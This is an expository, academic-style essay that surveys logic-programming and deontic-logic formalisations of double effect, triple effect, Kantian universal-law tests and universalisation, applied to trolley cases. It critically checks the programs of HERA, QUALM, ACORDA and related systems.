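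HERA also gives no double-effect verdict on leaving the switch alone. Inaction has no direct consequences in its models, so Lindner and colleagues list the principle as not applicable. This is a serious omission in a model of permissibility, because doing nothing is one of the bystander's two options.

An engineer has to write each model by hand, although Lindner and colleagues show how a robot could learn the utilities. Their robot starts out unsure whether cakes and deaths are good or bad, then sees people praise a cake and punish a death. Its confidence that double effect permits killing three people falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and its confidence that baking a cake is permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

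*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses Juno, a re-implementation of HERA that keeps the same test for causes and the same requirement of a positive total. Its condition on means, as printed, is slightly stricter because anything a bad consequence causes must be bad. An action therefore also fails if its harm causes something morally neutral.

### QUALM and the foggy loop

For QUALM, the programmer writes the rules and facts of a case, lists the available actions, names the goal and decides which effect is morally wrong. The program then tests whether the goal would have failed without that effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, adapt the procedure from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

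1. Abduction. The program finds actions that explain what happened and holds them fixed.
2. Intervention. It switches off the harm by blocking every rule that would derive it.
3. Prediction. It derives the consequences again and looks for the goal.

Two bombing raids that kill the same number of civilians illustrate the rule. In the terror raid, the deaths terrify the enemy into ending the war. If the program blocks the deaths, the war doesn't end, so the deaths are a means to peace and the raid is impermissible. In the tactical raid, destroying a military target ends the war. The war still ends if the program blocks the deaths, so they are a side effect.

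Saptawijaya and Pereira's most interesting example is a version of Loop in fog, in which the agent can see only part of the side track and takes it to be straight. Without its variables, the program is as follows (the arrow means "if", and a comma means "and"):

```
on_side_track ← divert
hit           ← on_side_track, man_there
saved         ← straight, on_side_track
saved         ← loop, hit, man_heavy
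straight      ← fog
loop          ← not fog
```

The facts are that there is fog and that the man is there and is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If the agent diverts the trolley, it runs onto the side track and hits the man. The fog makes "straight" true, so the first rule for "saved" applies. That rule still applies when the program blocks "hit", because it does not depend on the man. The five are saved whether or not the trolley hits him, so hitting him is a side effect and diverting the trolley is permissible.

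When the fog clears, "loop" replaces "straight", and only the second rule for "saved" can apply. That rule needs "hit", so the five die when the program blocks "hit". Hitting the man is now a means of saving them, so the same action is impermissible.

The track has looped all along. The rule that derives "straight" from "fog" describes what the agent will believe, but it is written exactly like the rules about trolleys. Saptawijaya and Pereira say that they judge the action from the agent's perspective. This is a reasonable way to treat permissibility, but it means the program cannot represent both the agent's belief that the track is straight and the fact that it loops. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic can, because it has a belief operator.

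After the fog clears, the agent can also ask whether the five would have lived if it had known about the loop and left the trolley alone. They would not have, because both rules for "saved" require the trolley to be on the side track. Saptawijaya and Pereira offer this as a way for the agent to justify itself, but the action still fails double effect given what the agent now knows.

### Triple effect and the man in the cart

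Kamm's doctrine of triple effect permits diverting the trolley in Loop, since the bystander acts *because* the trolley will hit the man, not *in order to* hit him. To formalise the doctrine, a programmer has to find a way to distinguish those two attitudes.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their version of double effect already includes triple effect, through the condition on means. But that condition forbids diverting the trolley in Loop, because if the program deletes the man, the trolley comes round and kills the people on the main track. Their version is therefore stricter than triple effect, which Kamm designed to permit diverting the trolley in this case. Dropping the condition on means would permit Loop, but it would also permit Footbridge, which fails no other condition in their simulation.

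Pereira and Saptawijaya instead look for an action that put the man in danger. They ask whether the trolley would have missed him if nobody had pushed him. In Loop, he was already on the track and nobody pushed him, so the answer is no and diverting the trolley is permissible. In a variant called Loop-Push, the side track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it. Without the push, the trolley would have missed him, so the answer is yes and the action is impermissible.

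These verdicts match the ones they attribute to Kamm, and 56% of respondents in a survey they cite also accepted diverting the trolley in Loop. But the query doesn't include the agent's reasons. A bystander who diverts the trolley because he hates the man gets the same verdict as one who wishes the man weren't there, even though, on Kamm's distinction, the first bystander acts in order to hit the man.

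Saptawijaya and Pereira also test this query on a harder case. The track loops, and the man on it turns out to be too light to stop the trolley. The agent pushes a heavy cart off a bridge onto the side track, then learns that a second man, heavy enough to stop a trolley, was hidden inside the cart. Saptawijaya and Pereira argue that hitting the hidden man was a means of saving the five, but that triple effect permits the push.

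Their printed program does not support the first part of this argument, because it includes the fact that the cart is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If the program blocks the collision with the hidden man, the trolley still hits the cart and the five still survive. Hitting the man is then a side effect, and the doctrine of triple effect is not needed to permit it. To get the result they report, a programmer has to remove the fact about the cart's weight, perhaps on the grounds that the cart was heavy enough only with the man in it.

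With that correction, the query for triple effect checks whether the trolley would have missed the hidden man if the agent had not pushed *him*. The program records only that the agent pushed the cart, so cancelling a push of the man changes nothing. The trolley still hits him, and the action is therefore permissible.

The verdict would be the same if the agent had known about the man from the start, so the agent's ignorance does not explain it, even though the story suggests that it does. If the programmer adds the facts about the man before the decision instead of after it, the same rules apply and the query returns the same answer. An agent who deliberately used a cart with a man inside would also pass.

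Even if the agent's knowledge stays the same, the verdict depends on describing the action as "push the cart". In the original program, one rule puts anything inside a pushed object on the track. Suppose that rule is replaced by one under which pushing an object counts as pushing whatever is inside it, and pushed things land on the track. Cancelling the push of the man then keeps him off the track, so the trolley misses him and the action becomes impermissible.

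An agent who really did not know about the man has a good defence, but that defence doesn't need triple effect. Before the discovery, the agent knew of only one person in the trolley's path, the lighter man. Hitting him did not help to stop the trolley, so ordinary double effect permits what the agent thought it was doing.

### When the death is not needed

Footbridge itself passes these tests if the programmer describes the harm as the man's death. A minimal program has three rules:

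```
hit   ← push
saved ← hit
dead  ← hit
```

If the wrong is "hit", blocking it removes the only way to derive "saved", so pushing the man is impermissible. If the wrong is "dead", blocking it leaves "push", "hit" and "saved" in place. His death is then a side effect, as in Mikhail's act tree, so the push is permissible.

HERA gives the same result. If the push and the hit have a utility of 0, the man's death −1 and the survival of the five +5, the total is 4, as in Switch. Forcing "dead" to be false does not endanger the five, which is the problem of closeness again.

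One of HERA's published examples has this problem. A boat is sinking under too much weight, and throwing the biggest person overboard will save the other three. HERA permits this. Lindner and colleagues explain that he would have drowned anyway, so throwing him overboard does not cause his death. But suppose he alone would have survived the sinking. Throwing him overboard would then cause his death, and the total would still be positive at 3 − 1 = 2. The others need his weight off the boat but do not need him to drown, so his death would not be a means to saving them, and HERA would still permit killing him.

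Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, get the usual verdict on Footbridge, that pushing the man is impermissible. They use a single fact, "deadOnTrack", for both his position and his death, so removing his death also removes the obstacle. They also give pushing him a utility of −1 in itself, so the push fails two conditions. If the programmer splits the fact in two and makes the push neutral, the push passes both.

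Merging facts is one repair, but the programmer has to know which facts to merge, because merging the wrong ones turns the death in Switch into a means.

Another repair is to count the collision as a harm, much as Mikhail counts battery as a wrong. This works for Footbridge, but an absolute ban on harmful means then covers very minor harms. If piercing someone's skin has a utility of −1, HERA forbids vaccination by needle, because piercing the skin is the means of delivering the vaccine. A person would point out that the patient agreed, but none of the three formalisations has a condition for consent.

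Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test avoids the problem in Footbridge because it deletes every statement about the man, not just the statement that he dies. It can go wrong when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a drug makes a patient sick for a day and then cures her. Because the bad effect names the patient, the program deletes every statement about her, including those it needs to derive the cure. It then wrongly classifies her sickness as the means of curing her. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same object.

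Pereira and Saptawijaya prefer counterfactuals to a rule against "intentional killing" partly because such a rule needs a carefully detailed description of the case. The problem of closeness shows that the counterfactual test needs one too.

### When something else would have stopped the trolley

Suppose the man on the footbridge is leaning against a heavy crate, and one push sends both onto the track with the man in front. The trolley hits him and stops. If he had not been there, it would have hit the crate and stopped. This time the programmer counts the collision as the harm:

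- hit := push
- crate_on_track := push
- five_die := not hit and not crate_on_track

If HERA forces "hit" to be false, the crate is still on the track and the five survive. The collision is therefore not necessary, and HERA does not classify it as a means. The push still saves the five, so the total is −1 + 5 = 4 and the action is permissible. QUALM's test also finds a side effect, but the man's body did stop the trolley, and the crate only made his death unnecessary.

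The result of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test again depends on how the action is named. If the action is named as pushing "the crate", it passes, because the push remains when the man is deleted. Naming it as pushing "the man" makes it fail, since deleting him also deletes the push.

If a backup that does not depend on the agent, such as a barrier further along the track, would save the five without the push, HERA does not count their survival as a consequence of the push. Only the harm is left in the total, so HERA forbids the push for lack of a good reason. QUALM's test still permits the push because the test has no proportionality condition.

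Pereira and Saptawijaya give an example with the same structure. Two allied countries carry out a terror bombing together, and either country's killings would be enough to end the war. If the program blocks only one country's killings, the war still ends, so those killings look like a side effect. The same is true of the other country's. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the allies as a single agent and blocking both sets of killings at once. That works when the causes obviously belong together, but the program cannot determine on its own which causes to group.

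Joseph Halpern's fuller definitions of causation offer another repair, though Lindner and colleagues consider them unnecessary for their examples. These definitions allow some of the actual facts to be held fixed while the suspected cause is cancelled. In the crate case, the trolley never hit the crate. If that fact is held fixed and the collision with the man is cancelled, the five die, so the collision counts as a cause of their survival. This repair requires the modeller to include events that did not happen, such as the trolley hitting the crate, and the program to search for the right facts to hold fixed.

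A program could also trace the chain of events that actually occurred and ignore what would have happened otherwise. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia formalised double effect in 2015 with a causal model of this kind. According to Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, it identifies causes by simple syntactic means, that is, from the form of the rules. A backup cause that never operated does not affect the result, but two programmers who write different rules for the same events may get different causes.

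*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) uses the situation calculus, another logic of actions and change, to define a counterfactual cause for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and generalises it to a notion of "achievement cause". The definition covers only causation, and the paper leaves agents' knowledge and belief to future work. Applying the definition to double effect would still require adding harms, intentions and proportionality.

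### Checking whole plans

A robot usually carries out a sequence of actions, and judging each one separately can be misleading, because a harmless step may prepare a harmful one and an undesirable step may make a large benefit possible. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore apply double effect to complete plans. Every action must be neutral or good in itself. The plan's goals must include something good and nothing bad, no harm in the final state may be a means to a goal, and the final state's total utility must be positive. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) builds on this approach to find the facts that explain why a plan is impermissible, such as the badness of a lie.

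The condition on total utility is flawed because it adds up every fact in the final state, including those the plan did not affect. Suppose an agent diverts a trolley from one person onto five. The survivor is worth +1 and each death −1, so the total is −4 and the plan is impermissible. If the description also includes ten onlookers, each worth +1 for being alive, the total becomes 6 and the plan passes. The 2017 version of HERA avoids this by counting only consequences that the action causes.

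Testing for means is also harder in a plan, because the same effect can occur several times. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give the example of a plan that lights a room with both an electric lamp and a candle so that an object becomes visible. Removing either light makes no difference, so the program has to remove both to discover that lighting the room was a means. But removing every occurrence does not always work. If a plan includes two presses of a toggle switch, removing both leaves the lamp in the same final state, while removing one changes it. The program therefore has to consider every combination of occurrences, and there are more than a billion combinations if a harmful effect occurs 30 times.

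They prove that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete. If a plan uses harm as a means, a short proof can show it by identifying a set of occurrences of the harm whose removal makes the goal fail. Showing that a plan does not use harm as a means requires ruling out every such set, and if P ≠ NP, as is widely assumed, no algorithm can do this quickly for all plans. This is a worst-case result. In the trolley cases, the harm occurs only once, so the check is trivial.

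A program can check that no action in a plan is wrong in itself by going through the actions once. Checking a plan against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder than co-NP-complete, because the program has to compare the plan's outcome with every other outcome the agent could reach. This version of double effect doesn't require that search because none of its conditions refers to alternatives. Adding the condition that no less harmful plan would achieve the same goal would require the program to search through other plans.

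## Duties, permissions and Kant's tests in formal terms

The programs for double effect classify one action or plan at a time as permissible or impermissible. They do not determine what follows from the result, such as whether the bystander in Switch must or merely may divert the trolley, or what someone who has already broken a duty should do next. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, covers these inferences.

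### Standard deontic logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard system, which starts from one operator, O(p), for "it is obligatory that p", and defines the other notions from it:

- Permissible: P(p) means not O(not p).
- Forbidden: F(p) means O(not p).
- Optional: neither O(p) nor O(not p).

Diverting the trolley is therefore permissible if there is no obligation to leave it alone. Many people seem to think the bystander may divert it but does not have to, which in this notation is P(divert) and not O(divert).

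The logic of obligation has two main principles. If O(p → q) and O(p) are both true, where O means "it is obligatory that", then O(q) is true. O(p) and O(not p) are never both true, so obligations cannot conflict. In the usual interpretation, a possible world is acceptable if everyone in it does what they ought to do in the actual world. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world, and P(p), which means that p is permitted, is true if p holds in at least one.

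### The broken promise

This simple system cannot cope with people who break their duties. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her on Saturday in any case. Let k stand for keeping the promise and a for apologising on Saturday. Four things seem true:

1. O(k): you ought to keep the promise.
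2. O(k → not a): it ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise.
3. not k → O(a): if you don't keep it, you ought to apologise.
4. not k: you don't keep it.

Lines 1 and 2 give O(not a), and lines 3 and 4 give O(a). The system rules out conflicting obligations, so four ordinary remarks about a promise contradict one another. The problem is that you keep the promise in every acceptable world, so those worlds don't determine what you should do after breaking it.

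Allowing conflicts doesn't help, because in systems of this type a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Rewriting line 2 as k → O(not a) removes the contradiction, but it also makes "if you keep the promise, you ought to burn her house down" true, because you don't keep the promise and an if-then statement with a false first part is automatically true. The rewritten system still implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

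A better repair makes the condition part of the obligation. O(a | not k) means that apologising is obligatory given that you break the promise. On a common interpretation, this formula is true if you apologise in the best of the worlds where you break the promise. O(not a | k) concerns the worlds where you keep it, so the two formulas do not conflict.

The logic then needs a rule for when a conditional obligation becomes an actual one. For José Carmo and Andrew Jones, the duty to apologise becomes actual once it is fixed that you won't keep the promise, and your own decision can fix this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes obligations too easy to escape. On Thursday you can still change your mind, so if you decide to stay at home, you should still have the duty to help rather than a duty to apologise.

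Another repair uses defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless there is information to the contrary. The "not fog" in Saptawijaya and Pereira's program for the foggy loop works like this. In Daniel Bonevac's version, the fact that you broke the promise takes precedence, so you can derive that you ought to apologise but not that you ought not to. The objection is that breaking a duty differs from having it overridden, and a logic for duties should be able to record the difference. A stronger duty overrode your duty to help your friend if you missed Friday because you were pulling a child out of a river, but not if you just stayed at home.

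### From a maxim to a contradiction

Deontic logic relates duties to one another but does not determine which duties people have. Immanuel Kant proposed a test for that, the formula of universal law, which allows people to act only on maxims that they could also will as laws for everyone. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "When I need money, I will get it by falsely promising to repay a loan."

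*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways for a machine to apply the test, but leaves the details open: checking for consistency, commonsense reasoning with defeasible rules, and a search for coherence that resembles belief revision. *Deontological Machine Ethics* points out that a bare consistency test might forbid only maxims that are obviously contradictory. For example, "Everyone who needs money makes false promises" leads to a contradiction only if the programmer adds facts about promises.

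Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, implemented the test in Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Singh used Carmo and Jones's logic, which *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (2018) had already translated into Isabelle's language. A maxim has three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in saying that a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone adopted the maxim. On an older reading, a maxim fails if the act would no longer be possible. That reading can forbid false promises, because promises would disappear if nobody trusted them, but it can't forbid killing, which stays possible however many people do it.

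In Singh's worked proof, a lie achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. Singh assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it. The goal therefore fails if everyone adopts the maxim of lying, so lying is prohibited. A joke does not need to be believed, and Singh reports a proof that joking is permissible.

Singh's printed definition of a "well-formed" maxim contains an error. Singh applies the test only to well-formed maxims to exclude degenerate ones such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". The formula for this denies, at every world, both "if C, then G" and "if C, then the agent does A". An ordinary if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so a well-formed maxim is one whose circumstances C hold in every world while the agent never does A and never reaches the goal G. Since that agent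 never adopts the maxim, "if everyone adopts it, it is ineffective" is automatically true, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim, including those about joking. This suggests that the proof about joking relies on contradictory assumptions. Requiring only that C *can* hold without G or A would match Singh's verbal explanation. Singh's eight tests of the system would not have exposed the error, because they check whether it can prohibit various acts but not whether it permits an innocent one.

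Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a fuller derivation for a false promise, worked out by hand in a new logic:

1. The maxim is that Karli will make a false promise to Jan in order to have money to travel.
2. The universal law replaces the names with variables: everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.
3. The programmer supplies three facts. Somebody else also wants travel money. A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
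4. Karli wills the universal law. Somebody therefore makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay, and they bring in no money.
5. Karli also wills to act on the maxim. In Olson's logic, this includes willing that the false promise will bring in the money.
6. Karli wills that the promise will and will not bring in the money. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible.

The third fact in step 3 is much too strong, since it means that one false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. It also makes the universal law unnecessary. Karli's own false promise is enough to stop people believing promises, so the contradiction follows even if nobody else lies. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic needs ways to express "few" and "most". With those, the contradiction would depend on the universal law, because trust would survive one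 lie but not thousands.

Another difficulty arises when the standard definition of obligation is applied to maxims, so that an act is obligatory if omitting it *for the same purpose* is impermissible. Olson shows that never helping anyone in order to have leisure time is impermissible, because willing anything requires being alive and nobody stays alive without help. It follows that Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure time, which is an odd reason for helping people.

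### Choosing the maxim

Both systems need a person to write the maxim, and the wording can change the verdict. A maxim of lying for easy money passes the test if it applies only to people called John Doe, because too few people have that name for their lies to destroy trust. Singh accepts that such a maxim should fail and that the system has no way to tell which circumstances are morally relevant. The test can also reject a maxim that should pass. "When I am a man, I will marry a man" seems to fail, because humanity would die out if all men did so. Kantians usually reply that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves.

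Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent this kind of tailoring. But a maxim must still describe the act, and Olson notes that a murder might pass if described as destroying a collection of cells.

### Never merely as a means

Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating a person merely as a means and requires treating them as an end too. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, added it to HERA, the software library that also checks double effect. Their models list the people involved, the goals of each action, and whether each event affects each person positively or negatively. The definitions are:

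- An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.
- On the first reading, it treats someone as a means if it causes an event that affects them and that event helps to cause a goal.
- On the second, broader reading, it treats someone as a means if the act itself or any of its direct consequences affects them.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

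In Switch, hitting the man does not help to save the five, so on the first reading he is not a means and the bystander may divert the trolley. On the second reading he is a means because the action affects him. None of the bystander's goals benefits him, so diverting the trolley is impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller choose between the readings, even though the choice reverses the verdict on the field's most familiar case.

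The test forbids some harmless acts that double effect permits. If Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see her pleased, and Alice's happiness is not one of his goals, he uses her merely as a means and the gift is impermissible. Taxi passengers must likewise include the driver's earnings among their goals. But the test permits some harmful means that HERA's double-effect rule forbids, such as amputating a man's leg to save his life. It would also allow vaccination by needle, since the patient is the one who benefits.

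In Lindner and Bentzen's version of the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice with the goal of keeping it forever. The loan affects her, and his goal affects her negatively, so borrowing is impermissible. But the model omits what he told her, so it would be the same if he had taken the money from her purse. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) instead attributes the wrong to deceiving Alice and forcing her into a situation to which she has not consented. The omission matters when a lie benefits the person who hears it. The care robot that lies to an elderly man to make him exercise fails HERA's test for double effect but passes this Kantian test because its goal is his health, even though one would expect Kant to reject the lie.

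As defined, neither reading condemns a man who watches Alice drown, because he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a second step, which is to choose a permissible action whose goals benefit the most people. This requires the man to rescue Alice, but it turns a duty that Kant thought left room for choice into a requirement to maximise the number of people who benefit. They also describe a problem case in which a talented artist prefers to be lazy. Kant thought such a person had a duty to himself to develop his talent, but the model can't distinguish doing so from being lazy, because both benefit him.

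### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Ordinary people also ask what would happen if everyone did the same, though they may mean something different from Kant. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), using "threshold problems", in which an action is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. The researchers propose that people imagine what would happen if everyone felt *free* to act. On this account, it is acceptable to be a dentist because most people don't want to be one, even though society would collapse if everyone became one.

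Let nᵢ be the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(n) the total utility if n people act. The probability that someone judges the action acceptable is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here τ sets how strongly the loss of utility affects judgement, and β is a general leaning towards yes or no. For example, if τ is 2 and β is −1, the probability is 0.73 when universal freedom would cause no loss of utility and 0.27 when it would cause a loss of one unit.

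In the main experiment, John is one of 20 people fishing on a lake when a more powerful hook comes on sale. Fewer than three users would do no damage, but more than seven would wipe out the fish. John knows that nobody else will use the hook. In one version, the others don't want it. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided against it to protect the fish. John's use of the hook has the same actual consequences in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and 44% in the second. Levine and colleagues recruited 1,000 people and excluded 394 for failing control questions, which left about 600 in the analysis.

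Participants might have thought the others avoided the hook because of an unwritten rule against it. In a follow-up with 250 people, the others on the lake again wanted the hook but refused it, this time out of loyalty to traditional fishing. When heavy use would destroy the fish, 51% accepted John's using the hook, compared with 93% when no amount of use would do any harm. An unwritten rule can't explain that difference, because the others behaved the same way in both versions.

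Another experiment separates this reasoning from Kant's. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise both his profits and the fishermen's, but if they all used it, the fish would die. John doesn't need fish, so his plan works however many people copy it. Under a test for practical contradiction, of the kind Singh and Olson want, he could use the oil. But only 42% of participants accepted his using it when the fishermen were interested in the oil, compared with 71% when they weren't. Participants seem to have been thinking about everyone's welfare rather than whether John's maxim would defeat itself.

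The model does not describe everybody. Levine and colleagues also asked 350 people about six levels of interest in the hook. 55% always found John's action acceptable, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to die. They fitted the equation only to the people who changed their answers. In a study of 191 children aged 4 to 11, the group averages differed in the predicted direction, but about four fifths of the children who heard two stories gave the same answer to both.

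Levine and colleagues also face the problem of choosing a maxim. They ask why people universalise "everybody may use the hook" instead of "everybody named John may use the hook", and leave the question open. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* classifies universalisation as a form of reasoning about what everyone could agree to.

### Rights, and one killing to prevent two

In Olson's logic, murdering a rival for a job is impermissible because, if every candidate did the same, the murderer could not hold the job securely. The derivation does not use the victim's right to life. Standard deontic logic has a similar gap, because "It is obligatory that the loan is repaid" does not specify who owes the money to whom, or that only the lender can cancel the debt. A logic of rights needs at least two more places in the formula, one for the person who has the duty and one for the person who holds the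 claim. It must also handle conflicting claims. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright draws on Kant's philosophy of law to argue that a logic should expose such conflicts so that people can qualify the rights and duties behind them.

It matters whose duty it is when one person's wrong would prevent wrongs by others. Suppose Ann can stop Ben and Carl from each murdering someone, but only by killing an innocent person herself.

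| Ann's choice | Killings in total | Killings by Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse | 2 | 0 |

The constraint forbids Ann to kill, but a program that minimises total killings would have her kill however large the penalty per killing, because refusing always incurs twice the total penalty.

Counting only Ann's own killings gives the right answer here, but it fails if she planted a bomb last week that will kill two people and can disarm it only by killing a third. Minimising her lifetime total would again require her to kill, which most defenders of constraints would reject. The constraint applies to what she does now, so a programmer can express it as a filter that removes every option in which she kills, and then rank the remaining options. The filter must also distinguish between kinds of killing, because removing every act that leads to a death would rule out diverting the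 trolley in Switch. The programmer can avoid this by limiting the filter to acts that use harm as a means.

Universalisation does not supply this constraint. If everyone killed one person whenever that would prevent two murders, there would be fewer killings. The maxim would still achieve its goal and total utility would rise, so Korsgaard's test and Levine and colleagues' equation both seem to permit Ann to kill. Lindner and Bentzen's test forbids it whenever the victim's death is her means of preventing the murders, no matter how many she would prevent.

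Deontologists who let catastrophe override a constraint need a threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, the filter removes killing one person to save two, or 999, but allows it to save more than 1,000. The number of lives at stake does not affect the verdict until it reaches the threshold, at which point one extra life reverses it. A large penalty can produce the same verdicts if it applies only to killings by the agent. If Ann incurs a penalty of 1,000 for each person she kills and 1 for each death she fails to prevent, she may kill one person to save 1,001.

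The two versions differ when there is more than one victim. Suppose Ann faces two separate choices, and in each she could kill one person to save 600. Both versions forbid both killings. If the programmer describes them as a single choice to kill two people and save 1,200, the fixed threshold permits it, but the penalty version forbids it because the penalty rises to 2,000. A programmer who chooses the fixed threshold must therefore also say what counts as one choice.

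An absolute filter has a different problem when every option involves a forbidden killing. It removes them all and leaves the program with nothing to recommend, although killing one person is surely better than killing ten. The program then needs a conditional obligation like the duty to apologise: given that Ann will kill someone, she ought to kill as few people as possible.

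## Intuition and deliberation as stages of a logic program

A program that filters out forbidden killings and then ranks the remaining options can implement a moral theory. Saptawijaya and Pereira also treat it as a model of how people make moral judgements, in which the filter is the intuitive process of dual-process theory and the ranking is the deliberative one. The two processes compete in this model. To model them collaborating, Saptawijaya and Pereira use a different feature of logic programming called tabling, which stores answers so that the program can look them up later.

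### A filter, then a ranking

The competing version runs in ACORDA, a system that looks ahead to the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, used it to model six trolley cases. Each run has three stages:

1. Abduction. This is reasoning that selects hypotheses that would make a goal true. Here the hypotheses are the available actions. The program assumes each one and derives how the story would end.
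2. Integrity constraint. An integrity constraint is a rule that discards any solution containing a stated combination of facts. This one discards every scenario in which the agent reaches the goal by intentional killing.
3. Preference. The program compares the scenarios that are left and keeps the one with the fewest deaths.

Switch and Footbridge go through the stages as follows:

| | Switch | Footbridge |
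|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Watch; throw the switch | Watch; push the man |
| Endings | Five die; one dies, unintentionally | Five die; one dies, intentionally |
| Left after the constraint | Watch; throw the switch | Watch |
| Left after the preference | Throw the switch | Watch |

The program classifies the killing in Footbridge as intentional because the programmer wrote a rule that if a human being stops the trolley, the ending counts as an intentional killing. QUALM's counterfactual test, by contrast, is meant to work out whether the killing is intentional. In one variant, a heavy rock stands on the bridge beside the man. The constraint rules out pushing the man but not pushing the rock, and the program selects pushing the rock because then nobody dies.

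In Switch, the second stage keeps both actions, so both are permissible. The third stage recommends only one. The program can therefore represent the difference between "may" and "must" that Sheskin and Baumard found in people's answers, as long as the user reads the permissible actions from the second stage and does not treat the final recommendation as a duty.

### Is the filter any quicker?

The constraint differs from the preference in that it applies to one scenario at a time, while the preference compares several. Saptawijaya and Pereira call the constraint reactive, and they call the preference "more involved reasoning" because the program has to compute the consequences of each action before it can compare them. But ACORDA also needs those consequences for the constraint. Before it can detect an intentional killing in Footbridge, it has to derive that pushing the man puts him on the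 track, that his weight stops the trolley and that he dies.

This is not necessarily a problem for the psychology. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, the main source for the competing version, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) accept that people unconsciously analyse causes and intentions before they react emotionally. They distinguish two kinds of emotion. "Alarm-bell" emotions make absolute demands, like the disgust that stops people eating contaminated food. "Currency" emotions add some weight for or against an option, as when someone wants ice cream on a hot day but also wants to stay slim. In their view, the reaction against pushing the man is an alarm bell, while utilitarian reasoning weighs harms like a currency.

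ACORDA's constraint resembles an alarm bell because it makes an absolute demand. Cushman and colleagues say that people can override an alarm bell with substantial effort, but nothing in ACORDA's trolley programs can override the constraint.

ACORDA also differs from Greene's theory in what triggers the intuitive response. In Greene's theory, the alarm responds to harming someone in a "personal" way, which involves more than using harm as a means. ACORDA gives the same verdict whether the agent pushes the man off the bridge or throws a switch that drops him, but in Greene's 2009 study of personal force, people approved of the drop far more often than the push.

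### The comparison that never happens

In Footbridge, ACORDA eliminates every scenario except watching before it counts deaths. Its verdict would be the same with 5,000 people on the track, because it never compares pushing the man with letting the others die.

Cushman and colleagues discuss two cases that show what this leaves out. In one, you decide whether to kill your boss because you and others dislike him. People answer quickly and overwhelmingly say no. In the other, you and a group of townspeople are hiding from soldiers when your baby starts to cry. The soldiers will kill everyone, including the baby, unless you smother it. People take a long time to answer and split fairly evenly.

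If the programmer describes both killings as intentional, the constraint removes both. Each case then has one option left, and the program cannot represent that one decision was easy and the other agonising. It also doesn't account for the people who would smother the baby, or for the many people who chose the sacrifice in Footbridge on Awad and colleagues' website.

Deleting the constraint would not make the two responses compete. Pereira and Saptawijaya's preference rule has clauses for deaths the agent allows and for unintended killings, but none for intentional killings. Without the constraint, the program would keep both watching and pushing the man as options, with no preference between them. If the rock were also there, the program would keep both pushing the man and pushing the rock as options, even though only pushing the man kills anybody. A programmer could add the missing clause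 and count all deaths equally, but then the program would always push the man to save five.

A finite penalty allows results between these extremes. Let *c* be the penalty for an intentional killing, measured in deaths, and *n* the number of people on the main track. The two options in Footbridge then have these costs:

- Pushing the man: 1 + *c*
- Watching: *n*

The program pushes the man if *n* is greater than 1 + *c*. With a penalty of 10, it lets five people die but pushes him if that saves twelve. Switch has no penalty, so the program compares one death with five and diverts the trolley as before.

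The gap between the costs gives a rough measure of how hard a case is. With a penalty of 5, killing the boss costs 6 and sparing him costs nothing. If seven people are hiding from the soldiers, including the baby, smothering it costs 6 and refusing costs 7, which is much closer. A modeller can turn the gap into a graded verdict by making the choice probabilistic:

P(push) = 1 / (1 + e^(1 + c − n))

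When *c* is 5, the probability of pushing the man is 0.27 with five people on the track and 0.88 with eight. When *c* is zero, as in Switch, the probability of diverting the trolley away from five people is 0.98.

Alternatively, the choice could stay deterministic while the penalty varies from person to person. Matching Awad and colleagues' figures would then require 51% of people to have a penalty below 4 in Footbridge. But 72% accepted the sacrifice in Loop, where the man's body also stops the trolley, so a single penalty for intentional killing cannot fit both cases. The 19% who refused in Switch would also need a penalty for unintended killing.

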